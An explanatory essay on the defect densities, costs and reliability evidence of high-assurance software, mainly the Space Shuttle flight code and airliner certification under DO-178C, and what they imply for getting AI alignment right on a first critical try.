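# Defect rates and costs of high-assurance safety-critical software, and what they suggest about getting AI alignment right first time

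## What defect rates measure and why alignment researchers cite them

High-assurance software is software whose makers must show, before anyone depends on it, that it will behave as required. It controls airliners, driverless trains and spacecraft. In a few cases, its builders have removed nearly every error, and the cost is on record. AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For years, people worried about very capable AI have asked whether the record of high-assurance software offers hope or a warning if a safe AI must work the first time it matters.

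In this debate, the "first time" means the first critical try, which is the first deployment of an AI so capable that nobody could reverse a failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, where the irreversible failure is the death of everyone on Earth. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, though how much they can learn is disputed. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) illustrates the idea with the Viking 1 Mars lander. NASA lost the lander in 1982 when a battery-software update overwrote the code that pointed its antenna, leaving no way to send a correction.

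The comparison with careful software is older than today's language models. In 2011, readers of LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on alignment appeared, were discussing *They Write the Right Stuff*, a 1996 magazine article about the programmers of the Space Shuttle's flight code. The last three versions of that code had one known error each. Several readers objected that the shuttle team's reliability depended on high spending and a slow pace that few other projects could bear. One expected a self-amplifying AI to be an ideal source of corner cases, the unusual inputs and interactions that planning misses.

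How hard alignment is could affect a good deal of policy. The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that the case for much more funding is strong if alignment is about as big a job as the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in current money, but that an enforced pause is the only rational course if alignment is close to impossible. Past projects with known error counts and budgets are one of the few sources of numbers for judging the difficulty. Those numbers need some care, because the most quoted figure, errors per thousand lines of code, does not measure how often a system fails.

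### Defects, specifications and envelopes

A defect, also called a fault or a bug, is a flaw in requirements, design, code or data that can make a system behave wrongly. One defect in the standard library of the Java programming language was a good example because it was only one line long. Bloch (2006), who wrote the line, describes the defect in *Extra, Extra*.

The code performs a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. To find the middle, it added the lowest and highest remaining positions and halved the sum. Java stores these positions as 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. If the list has 1.5 billion entries and the wanted value is in the upper half, the first step works, but the second adds 750,000,000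 to 1,499,999,999. The result should be about 2.25 billion but wraps round to about minus 2.04 billion. The code halves that, tries to read the entry at a negative position, and stops with an error.

About nine years passed before this broke anyone's program. Until then, the line was a latent defect, meaning an undiscovered defect in released software. Some defects survive longer. *Good enough reliability models* charts the survival of 2,860 security flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system. The number surviving falls quickly over the first thousand days, then slowly and steadily out beyond sixteen years.

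A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough that someone can check the system against it. For binary search, it might require the program to take a sorted list and a value, and return a position where the value appears or report that it is absent. Bloch's code violated this on very long lists. But a specification can itself be flawed. This one allows any matching position when the value appears several times, so a program that needs the first one may fail even though the search meets its specification. In *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, Rushby (2013) makes the general point that correctness is relative to requirements, and the requirements may be mistaken.

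The operating envelope is the range of conditions and inputs for which a system's makers designed and checked it. Here it ended at lists of about a billion entries, a limit nobody had written down. Bloch recalls that longer lists were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006, so people were by then using the same code outside its envelope.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as required. Code can be free of defects even when its owners have no good grounds for believing that it is. Bloch's repair halves the difference between the two positions and adds the result to the lower one, so that no intermediate result exceeds the integer limit. Bloch strongly suspected that the repaired search was free of defects, but he did not claim to know it. His caution was wise, because a reader at Nokia pointed out that a repair he had first published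 for C and C++ relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined.

### Why density and failure rate come apart

Defect density is the number of known defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC), so a 10,000-line program with twenty known defects has a density of 2 per KLOC. Failure rate is how often a system misbehaves, per hour of operation or per use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use a rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure on demand for a system that acts only when needed, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor.

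A program that fails on some input will fail on it again whenever it is in the same internal state, until someone repairs it. Software can still be given a failure rate because, as Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, nobody can predict which inputs will arrive or which unseen inputs would trigger a defect.

Suppose a program of *S* thousand lines has *N* defects, and that use triggers the first at a rate λ₁, the second at λ₂, and so on. If the defects act separately, then

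density = *N* / *S*, and failure rate ≈ λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N.

Defect density counts the terms in that sum but ignores their sizes. For example, one 10,000-line program might have a single defect that ordinary use triggers every hour, while another of the same length has a hundred defects that ordinary use triggers once in a thousand years each. The second has a hundred times the defect density, at 10 per KLOC against 0.1. But the first fails about 8,766 times a year and the second once in ten years, so the first fails nearly 88,000 times as often.

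The example is invented, but real defects differ this much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in every 5,000 years of execution. In *Software metrics* (1999), Fenton and Neil cite a related observation, published by Edward Adams of IBM in 1984, that a small proportion of the latent faults causes most of the failures users see. Testers tend to find the frequently triggered defects first, so later repairs improve reliability less and less, even though each still lowers the defect count by one.

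Evidence of this quality is scarce. Most published fault data don't include how much people used the software, as Jones (2020) noted in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Adams had usage data because IBM charged its customers by machine usage.

Without it, a defect count can mislead. Fenton and Neil describe two releases of a large commercial system divided into hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then showed almost no faults in operation. Testers had probably worked hardest on those modules and removed their faults, but Fenton and Neil had no record of testing effort to confirm this, and they do not claim that the pattern holds everywhere. A low count can mislead too. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* cites a report from Hewlett-Packard that several systems with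 no defects after release had never been used.

### How many defects ordinary software has

Gerard Holzmann, of the Laboratory for Reliable Software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, says the industry's rule of thumb is roughly one residual defect per thousand lines of code after all reviews and tests. Exceptional effort can sometimes reduce that to one per ten thousand, but nobody knows how to reliably reach zero in large applications.

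The number of defects then depends mostly on the size of the program. Holzmann puts the software of the first Moon landing at the equivalent of 7,500 lines of C, and guesses that a modern return would need 5 to 10 million. The rule of thumb gives seven or eight defects for the first landing's software and 7,500 for a program of 7.5 million lines, or 750 with exceptional effort. Holzmann expects most of them to be harmless, but one could end a mission.

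Other reported defect rates are higher. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* puts the average for known defects after release at 5 to 10 per KLOC in the United States and Europe, and treats anything below 2 as good. yegor256's lecture slides, *Defects Density*, quote the software author Steve McConnell's range of 1 to 25 errors per thousand delivered lines. The shuttle article's benchmark of 5,000 errors in a commercial program of 420,000 lines is about 12 per KLOC. InfoQ (2013) reports that averages for open-source projects scanned automatically by the company Coverity were as low as 0.25 per KLOC in 2009 and as high as 0.81 in 2010.

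These figures measure different things. Coverity's number covers only defects its scanner can detect, such as memory corruption and uninitialised variables, and part of the change in that number came from the company adding new checks to the scanner. Some organisations count only failures after release, while others count every fault since a chosen stage of testing. Different rules for counting lines in the same language can also change a program's measured length as much as fivefold, so the same ten defects could be 1 per KLOC under one rule and 5 under another. An average also hides where the defects are concentrated. In one commercial system of 1.7 million lines, users reported 481 faults in a year, a respectable 0.3 per KLOC, but 80 of them were in a single subsystem of 4,000 lines, which had 20 per KLOC.

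A hundredfold gap in defect rates between two projects probably still reflects a real difference, but a two- or threefold gap may be an artefact of counting. Aviation engineers are even more wary of inferring failure rates from defect counts. DO-178C, the guidance document for airliner software, offers no method for predicting reliability from defect detection rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

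### Process, testing and proof

If counting defects cannot show that a system is fit to rely on, its builders need other evidence. They usually get it from a mixture of disciplined process, testing and proof.

In a disciplined process, engineers start from what the whole system must do and how it could cause harm, derive requirements for the software, refine those in stages down to code, and keep a record that links each line of code to the requirement it serves. Reviewers who did not write the code look for errors at every stage. This process removes defects, but it provides only indirect evidence about the software, because people must infer the software's quality from how the work was done. Regulators demand more of this work where they want a lower failure rate, yet no obvious formula connects the two, which Rushby calls a conundrum. Rushby answers that checking does not in itself make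 the software more correct but gives people better reason to believe that it is correct.

Testing means running a program and comparing what it does with what it should do. Much testing looks for defects, using inputs chosen to exercise every part of the code. Statistical testing instead estimates the failure rate, so testers must draw inputs at random in the proportions that real use will produce. If a program fails on one use in a thousand, the chance that it passes 3,000 such tests in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so 3,000 clean runs are fair evidence that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. Showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests, which makes it impractical to test for the most demanding targets. The result also holds only while real use resembles the tests.

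Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a system meets its specification. Verifiers describe the program and the specification in logic, then derive proof obligations, the statements they must prove before the program counts as verified. A proof covers every input the specification allows, including those no tester would think of. It also depends on a trusted base, which is everything it assumes without proof: the hardware, the tools and the specification itself.

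Binary search shows what can go wrong there. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved a version of it correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls* and tested it, but it contained the same defect as Bloch's. Bentley's proof assumed the midpoint line computes an average, which is true for ordinary whole numbers but can be false for 32-bit ones. A computer-checked proof that modelled the machine's arithmetic would have required showing that the sum never exceeds 2,147,483,647. Nobody could have proved this for lists of every length, and the failed proof would have exposed the defect.

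Rushby, drawing on joint work with Littlewood, gives a way to combine the different kinds of evidence. Call software perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the chance of failure, so

P(failure) = P(failure, if imperfect) × P(imperfect).

Statistical testing provides evidence about the first factor, while the development process and proofs provide evidence about the second. Suppose a reactor's shutdown software must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Assessors who rely on testing alone treat the software as certainly imperfect, which sets the second factor to 1. They must then demonstrate the 1 in 10,000 by running the software, which is very expensive. If the quality of the development work justifies a 10 per cent chance that the software is imperfect, they need only demonstrate 1 in 1,000, which takes about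 a tenth as many tests. Multiplying the factors this way requires the assessors' beliefs about them to be independent, and Rushby points to more conservative methods for when they are not. The 10 per cent is harder to estimate. Rushby interprets it as the share of imperfect programs among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same task by the same methods, and almost none of those programs exist.

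## The Space Shuttle's flight software

NASA's Space Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011, and its crews could not control it without working software. The pilot's controls sent electrical signals to computers, which commanded the jets, the engines and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In most aircraft of the time, cables and linkages ran from the controls to those surfaces. The shuttle's computers also lit the main engines, released the spent boosters and steered the vehicle into orbit. Andrew Klausman, who managed the shuttle's backup software, says in SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* that at some points in a flight, 120 milliseconds without control could have meant losing the shuttle.

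### Four identical computers and a fifth

IBM wrote the main flight program, which was about 420,000 lines long, and the team that maintained it had passed to Lockheed Martin by 1996. *Statistical Software Engineering* (National Research Council, 1996) describes another 1.4 million lines that never flew, which engineers used to build, test and simulate the flight code. These tools needed the same care, because a flaw in them could hide an error in the flight code or add a new one. *Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988), a history written for NASA, gives an example. In June 1983, days before the seventh flight, an IBM employee found a defect in the latest version of the compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions. Programmers had already compiled more than 200 modules of flight code with it, and the team had to check them all before launch.

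The original flight computers had room for just over 100,000 words of 32 bits, or about 0.4 megabytes. The software for the test flights came to 500,000 words, so the crew loaded one part for the ascent, another for orbit and another for the return.

During ascent and descent, four computers ran identical copies of the program. Whenever the program took an input, sent an output or moved to a new task, each computer sent the others a three-bit code and waited up to 4 milliseconds for theirs. If one computer's code was wrong or late, the others ignored that computer from then on. The computers also compared summaries of their latest commands about six times a second, and three mismatches in a row counted as a failure.

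This arrangement protects against broken hardware but not against a defect in the program, because four identical copies with the same data will make the same error. NASA therefore had Rockwell, the company that built the shuttle, write a smaller program for a fifth computer, with enough functions to finish an ascent or bring the crew home. The crew had to switch to it manually, because a software fault might have triggered an automatic switch too early. According to the National Research Council, no crew had needed it in flight by the mid-1990s.

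The backup also introduced a problem. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first launch was due, the astronauts tried to start it and could not. In an account excerpted by the NASA Office of Logic Design, NASA's Jack Garman explains that the fifth computer could not have started correctly while the main program was already running in the other four. The shuttle flew two days later.

### How the team kept errors out

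Anyone from an astronaut to an IBM programmer could request a change to the code, and a NASA board decided which requests to accept. Accepted changes went into detailed requirements documents, which filled 40,000 pages by the mid-1990s. One upgrade, which let the shuttle navigate by GPS satellites, changed 6,366 lines of code and had a 2,500-page specification. Programmers could not alter a line unless the specification called for it. Tomayko found that it took an average of two years to put a new requirement into operation.

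Programmers then wrote the code and inspected it line by line with their colleagues. Members of a separate verification group also inspected it. Such inspections produced over half of the discrepancy reports, the team's formal records of places where the software did not meet its specification.

The verification group had its own managers, a little under half as many people as the development group, and 35 per cent of the software budget. Its members assumed that the code they received was untested, and they could argue that the requirements were wrong. They ran 1,020 planned tests on the software for the first flight. The developers wanted to leave them no errors to find. By 1996, according to *They Write the Right Stuff*, the team was finding 85 per cent of its errors before formal testing began and 99.9 per cent before delivery to NASA.

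NASA then spent six to nine months testing each release with real flight hardware and training crews on it. From 1988 an outside company also checked the work, but funding limited how much it could cover. Zelkowitz and Rus, in *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation*, report that the company started by checking 15 of the software's functions and was down to six by 1992.

When anyone found an error, the team did four things:

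1. They removed the error.
2. They identified its root cause.
3. They corrected the weakness in the process that had let it escape earlier detection.
4. They searched the rest of the software for similar errors.

The last step could turn up something worse than the original error. In crew training, the shuttle's robot arm once stopped moving as its wrist approached a full turn, because of how the software rounded a number. The team found eight similar calculations elsewhere. Seven were harmless, but the eighth helped point the main antenna and could have cut off contact with the ground at a critical time.

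The team did not fix every flaw it found. Any change might introduce a new error, so programmers fixed minor flaws only when they had another reason to change the module, and some issues stayed open for more than nine years. NASA could also waive a repair and warn the crew instead. Richard Parten, the first head of NASA's shuttle software division, told Tomayko, "We are dependent on smart pilots." By the seventh flight, the list of waived repairs ran to more than 200 pages.

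### What it cost

NASA had spent about $200 million on the software by the first flight, ten times its initial estimate of $20 million. Tomayko blames the overrun on changes to the requirements, of which there were more than 2,000 between 1975 and 1981. Tools were also a large part of the work. In the mid-1970s, IBM had as many people writing software for the development laboratory as writing flight code.

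By 1996 the team had 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year, or about $135,000 per person. They were mostly modifying a program that already worked. Zelkowitz and Rus give the size of nine successive releases, which added or modified 44,840 lines on average, about a tenth of the program. Releases came about once a year, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), although each took up to 28 months and several were in progress at once. So the cost was roughly

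$35,000,000 / 44,840 lines ≈ $780 per line changed.

The cost per line depends on what is counted. Zelkowitz and Rus mention at least 22 releases between 1981 and 1999, which is closer to 1.2 a year and lowers the cost to about $640 per line. On average, only 26,490 of the changed lines were in the core program that every mission shared, and dividing the budget by those alone gives about $1,320 per line. The $35 million included work that changed no flight code but excluded NASA's own testing, the backup program and the outside checkers. The cost was probably between several hundred and a couple of thousand 1990s dollars per line. At one release a year, the 260 people changed about 170 lines each, which is less than one line per working day.

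### Two counts of the remaining errors

*They Write the Right Stuff*, Charles Fishman's article in *Fast Company*, gave the figures that made the team famous: one error in each of the last three versions, and 17 in total across the last eleven. One error in 420,000 lines is 0.0024 errors per KLOC, about 400 times lower than Holzmann's rule of thumb for ordinary software. *The Legacy of Space Shuttle Flight Software* (Hickey, Klausman and colleagues, 2011), written by members of the team, credits their process with one of the lowest defect rates in the industry.

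One of those colleagues, James Orr, later published a much less flattering set of numbers. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, counts 2,764 errors that people found before the first flight, in 16 major releases to NASA's laboratories, simulators and launch site. About 55 of them could have killed a crew, by Orr's rough estimate. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up during launch and its crew died, in an accident that had nothing to do with software. At that point the program still contained more than 300 errors, which people went on to find over the next 25 years. Taking the program's later size of 420,000 lines,

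300 errors / 420 KLOC ≈ 0.7 per KLOC.

That is 300 times the density in Fishman's article, and close to Holzmann's figure for ordinary software.

Part of the gap comes from real improvement. Fishman reports that the team cut its error rate by 90 per cent in the decade before 1996. NASA also grounded the Shuttle for more than two and a half years after Challenger, and the team used the time to search the code again.

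Hindsight explains another part of the difference. Fishman could count only the errors found by 1996, when the latest versions were new. Orr's count for the 1986 software included errors that took up to 25 years to appear. Even if two versions of a program have equally many errors, the newer one will look better because people have had less time to find them.

The two counts probably also assign errors to versions differently. Fishman does not explain his method, but he must be assigning each error to the version that introduced it, because a version could have just one error while much older errors remained in the code it inherited. The errors should therefore be divided by the lines each version changed, rather than by all 420,000. Eleven versions with about 45,000 changed lines each total about 495,000 lines, so 17 errors is 0.034 per KLOC. This is still excellent, but it is 14 times the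 rate people usually calculate. Finally, the team's severity scale for discrepancy reports extended down to mistakes in paperwork, so many of Orr's 300 were probably trivial.

Orr's number is the better guide to how many defects were aboard a shuttle in flight, but it is a minimum because it excludes defects that nobody has found.

### Errors that could have killed a crew

In September 1981 a fuel spill loosened some of the shuttle's tiles and delayed its second flight, so the crew went back to Houston for more practice. On 30 September they were in the simulator, rehearsing an emergency landing in Spain with all three main engines out, when the four main computers froze at the same time. About ten seconds later the crew switched to the backup computer, which worked.

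The error, which the team filed as DR 25365R, was in code that operates a set of valves. These let the shuttle's small steering jets draw propellant from the tanks of its larger manoeuvring engines. The code needed several passes to do its job, and kept a number in memory to mark which step came next. Orr sets out what happened if the third engine failed between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second:

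1. The valve code started again before it had finished its first steps, and nothing reset the number.
2. The number now matched none of the steps. The code had no check for this, so the computer jumped to an unrelated part of the program.
3. The instructions there corrupted the record that the processor uses to keep its place, and switched on a warning of an arithmetic overflow.
4. The operating system logged the warning, restored the corrupted record, and immediately met the same warning again. It repeated this every 345 microseconds, and no other program ran.

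The first crew had flown with this error in April. Orr puts their chance of having the engine failures needed to trigger it at less than 1 in 240.

The team followed its rule and audited all the code that spread its work over several passes. It still missed a similar error in the same valve software. If a second engine failed within 1.5 seconds of the start of a valve change, the steering jets could fire with no propellant, and switching to the backup would not have restored the propellant. Orr thinks someone examined the relevant variable in 1981 and explained it away because the requirements were confusing. The error flew on nearly every mission up to Challenger. A reviewer found it in March 1986 while reading the code for another reason.

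In the second famous case, DR 56938, the defect came close to flying but never did. On 26 June 1984 the computers aborted a launch with six people aboard, six seconds before lift-off and after the main engines had started. About a month later, the team discovered a timing problem in the software on board that day. To release the boosters, the computers had to send an "arm" command and then a "fire" command to a piece of hardware called the master events controller. The gap between the commands changed if two particular modules ran in the same 40-millisecond cycle, which had a 1 in 6 chance of happening.

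Engineers believed the hardware would cope but asked for a test to make sure. The test, on 27 August, hours before the next launch attempt, showed that it would not. NASA postponed the launch for two days while programmers wrote and tested a fix. There was no single obvious mistake. Orr attributes the error to accumulated changes since the first flight, together with the wrong belief about the hardware.

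Other errors on Orr's list were far less likely to have any effect. One mattered only if an engine failed within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition, and Orr puts the chance of that at roughly 1 in 100,000.

In all, the team either released 17 errors of the highest severity after the first flight or discovered them in code already flying. (These are not the 17 in Fishman's article.) People found all of them on the ground, in simulators, tests or reviews. Crews were exposed to six, four of which were aboard the first flight. That flight is the nearest thing in the shuttle's history to a first critical try, since it carried two people and the software had never flown the vehicle to orbit. It succeeded even though the software still contained fatal errors. The team had removed most such errors by using simulators as a substitute for flight, and the situations that would have triggered the rest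 did not arise.

The team found the last five of the six during the pause after Challenger. After flights resumed in 1988, nobody found another error in the main program that had put a crew's lives at risk in flight. By then the shuttle had flown for five years, and the team had spent more than two years after that searching for errors.

### NASA's estimate of the risk

NASA's study *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) used 30 years of flight experience to calculate how risky earlier missions had been. Orr reports that the calculated chance of a software error causing a catastrophe during ascent fell from 1 in 600 on the first flight to 1 in 4,400 by the STS-133 mission in 2011.

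This understates how much the software improved. The first two astronauts had ejection seats, unlike later crews, and the 1 in 600 is the chance of a catastrophic error that they could not have survived by ejecting. But the rest of the shuttle became safer at a similar pace. The chance of losing the crew and vehicle from any cause fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90, so software made up about 2 per cent of the total risk at both dates.

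No shuttle was ever lost to a software error, but that is weak evidence for either estimate. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 600 per flight for all 135 flights, the chance of no such loss would have been (599/600)¹³⁵, or about 80 per cent. A clean record was therefore likely with the software of either 1981 or 2011.

### Why the software was as good as it was

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, wrote about the team's methods in *Learning from the Past to Face the Risks of Today* (2013). She rejects claims that the software was "perfect" or "bug free". Errors in flight kept some missions from fully achieving their objectives and almost destroyed expensive hardware. But Leveson still regards the software as a remarkable achievement, and in a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) she cites the shuttle as proof that the unreliability of most software is not technically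 necessary.

Leveson gives the team's culture as much credit as its procedures, and perhaps more. Many members stayed for years or for their whole careers, and astronauts were their friends and neighbours. When errors got through, investigators usually traced them to a lapse in the process or a period of low morale. One lapse occurred in 1982, when a programmer turned a fixed limit of 0.05 g into a value that NASA could set for each mission. Somebody supplied the new value in the wrong units, which made it 1.61. The team had released the change after inspecting it but not testing it, because it looked so simple. Crew training exposed the error before it could affect a flight. Orr (2010), in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, says that morale and staff turnover were at their worst while aerospace companies were merging, from 1993 to 1998, a period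 that includes the publication of Fishman's admiring article.

The computers' small memory also helped. IBM's first version of the ascent program needed 140,000 words, more than the computers could hold, so the team had to cut it. For years afterwards, NASA generally refused any new function that would have displaced an existing one. Leveson thinks this kept the software from growing out of control and forced its designers to divide it into manageable pieces. Teams with plenty of memory need another way to enforce that discipline.

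Outside reviewers also pointed out weaknesses in the process. Inspectors paid too little attention to abnormal situations. Developers had little contact with the engineers who studied hazards to the whole vehicle, so nobody traced those hazards to particular pieces of code. This fits Orr's list, in which most of the dangerous errors could be triggered only by an engine failure or some other emergency.

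Finally, when the software went wrong in orbit, astronauts or Mission Control could usually take over by hand. Leveson considers this a major lesson for anyone rushing to build fully autonomous systems. People had far less time to help during the ascent. The crew could switch to the fifth computer, but in the booster fault of 1984 they would have had four seconds to do it.

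## Airliner software and the one-in-a-billion failure target

By the shuttle's last year, NASA put the chance of a software catastrophe during ascent at 1 in 4,400. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so at the same risk per flight they would lose more than twenty airliners daily. Aviation regulators call a failure catastrophic if it would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. They require such a failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the operational life of all aircraft of one type.

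Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate the required failure rate in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. All the aircraft of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights in total, averaging about 90 minutes each. For them to fly that many hours without a catastrophe, the failure rate must be no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion.

The European guidance on the rule, AMC 25.1309, derives the same figure from accident statistics. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. If new designs are to do no worse, the combined rate of all such failures must not exceed 10⁻⁷ per hour. The guidance assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divides this rate equally among them, which allows each 10⁻⁹ per hour. The target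 therefore applies to each kind of failure separately, and an aircraft that only just met it for all 100 would have a catastrophe every ten million hours on average.

### Levels of software

Engineers first analyse how each aircraft system could fail and how bad the result would be. They then assign each piece of software a level based on the worst failure it could contribute to. The levels come from DO-178C, the guidance that American and European regulators accept for airborne software.

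| Level | Worst result of a failure | Target for the system, per flight hour | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | below 10⁻⁹ | 66 | Every condition, shown to affect the decision it belongs to |
| B | Hazardous | below 10⁻⁷ | 65 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | below 10⁻⁵ | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | below 10⁻³ | 28 | No requirement |
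| E | No effect on safety | none | none | No requirement |

An objective is something the developers must show, for example that they have documented the requirements. The counts come from Rushby and apply to DO-178B. Its successor, DO-178C, has slightly different counts.

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists three main activities for Levels A to D: testing against the requirements, measuring how much of the code those tests exercise, and tracing between requirements and code in both directions. Tracing helps find required functions that are missing from the code and functions in the code that no requirement calls for.

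The one objective that DO-178B adds between Levels B and A concerns the last column of the table. Suppose a program acts if condition A is true and at least one of B and C is true. One test can execute the statement, and two can make the decision come out both ways. Level A requires evidence that each condition matters on its own, which takes four tests:

| Test | A | B | C | Does the program act? |
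|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. If a programmer had left out C, test 4 would fail.

Level A also requires independence for more of the objectives, meaning someone other than the author must do the checking. Developers must also examine any machine code the compiler adds that has no counterpart in the source. All this work compares the program with its requirements. Since the tests are based on those requirements, they are unlikely to reveal a missing or wrong one.

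Evidence on what the higher levels cost is weak. Suppliers rarely publish their figures, and companies have little reason to build the same system twice at different levels. The number of objectives gives a crude indication, doubling from Level D to Level C but rising by only nine from C to A. Vance Hilderman, a certification consultant and trainer, has published estimates with a similar pattern, in which Level C costs roughly a third more than Level D, and Level A less than a tenth more than Level B. These are rules of thumb from someone who sells certification services. Counting objectives is no more reliable, because one objective might take a day of paperwork and another months of testing.

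### Why testing cannot show that the target is met

The earlier reasoning about 3,000 clean test runs also applies to hours of operation. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that testers cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*.

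Bringing this bound down to 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take 340 years. A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century, provided nobody changed the software in that time.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a lower figure of 115,000 years, or a billion hours, but it gives less confidence. After a billion hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of getting through another billion is only about 50 per cent.

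In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways round the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They first considered reliability growth models, which track how the failure rate falls as testers remove defects and extrapolate from there. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli assumed that the trend would continue and estimated when the program would reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. The testers would have to remove 23 defects, and the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. (This matches the earlier figure by coincidence.) For five other programs, the estimate ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

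Faster testing helps only systems that are mostly idle between inputs. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could finish testing in about 16 months. But a flight-control system takes ten or more inputs every second, so it has little idle time to skip.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini made a broader version of the argument. They looked at testing, reliability growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice, and concluded that even a combination of them would often fall short of the target by several orders of magnitude. They argued that nobody could justify such a strong claim about the software before it entered service, not that the software was unsafe. Society could use such systems with limited confidence, refuse to use them, or openly accept a weaker target at first.

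Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed the debate after 20 years and stood by their conclusion. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but testing was now limited by how far the simulator and the program that judged the answers could be trusted. Some engineers they respected had rejected failure probabilities for software altogether. Others had used the 1993 argument to defend DO-178B, reasoning that regulators were right not to demand a demonstration that nobody could give. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that recommended practices are a reasonable way to get good software, but found little hard evidence of how well they work. For instance, nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

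### What process and long service can add

Bloomfield and Rushby think the missing confidence can come from the development process and from time in service. As with the reactor's shutdown software, trust in the process reduces the testing needed. If the process justifies 95 per cent confidence that the software contains no dangerous faults, then under conservative Bayesian inference, *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more, instead of *n*.

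They also argue that nobody needs confidence in the fleet's whole life on the first day. In the first year, only a few aircraft of a new type will be flying, perhaps for 100,000 hours in total. Confidence in that year requires about 10,000 hours of testing, which is feasible. If the year passes without a failure, the hours flown justify confidence in a larger fleet the next year, and so on.

The early passengers bear most of the uncertainty in this scheme. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an invented example in which 90 per cent of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the analysis was wrong for the other 10 per cent, which have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger on a new type who knows nothing else about it faces a risk of

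0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

or 10,000 times the certified figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the certifiers made a mistake.

Strigini suggests adding a second, more modest argument that would still hold if the first failed. If this second argument guaranteed that even the bad types had an accident probability no worse than 10⁻⁴, the passenger's risk would fall to about 10⁻⁵. Safe operation then lowers the figure further, because a type with an accident probability of 10⁻² would soon have an accident. This way of gaining confidence works only if society can survive the failures that reveal a bad design and can withdraw the design afterwards.

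In 2013, Rushby judged that airliners' service record was long enough to support a software failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and perhaps below 10⁻⁸. He could not tell how much of this was due to DO-178B, because the record fits two explanations. The standard might produce software that is almost certainly perfect, meaning that it never suffers a critical failure. Or it might leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of imperfection, while extensive testing of whole aircraft keeps the failure rate of any imperfect program below 1 in 1,000, even though that testing earns no formal credit in software assurance.

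Updates complicate this, because an operating record applies only to the version of the software that produced it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent methods for applying evidence from an old version of a system to a new one. One of them requires assuming that the change was an improvement.

### Independently written versions

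If engineers cannot show that one program is reliable enough, they might be able to show it for a group of programs that vote, each written by a separate team from the same specification. If three programs each give a wrong answer once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, the chance that two are wrong on the same run is about 3 in 10¹². Butler and Finelli calculate that this system, at one run a second, would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without assuming independence, they can say only that its chance of failing in a given hour is between zero and about 1 in 100.

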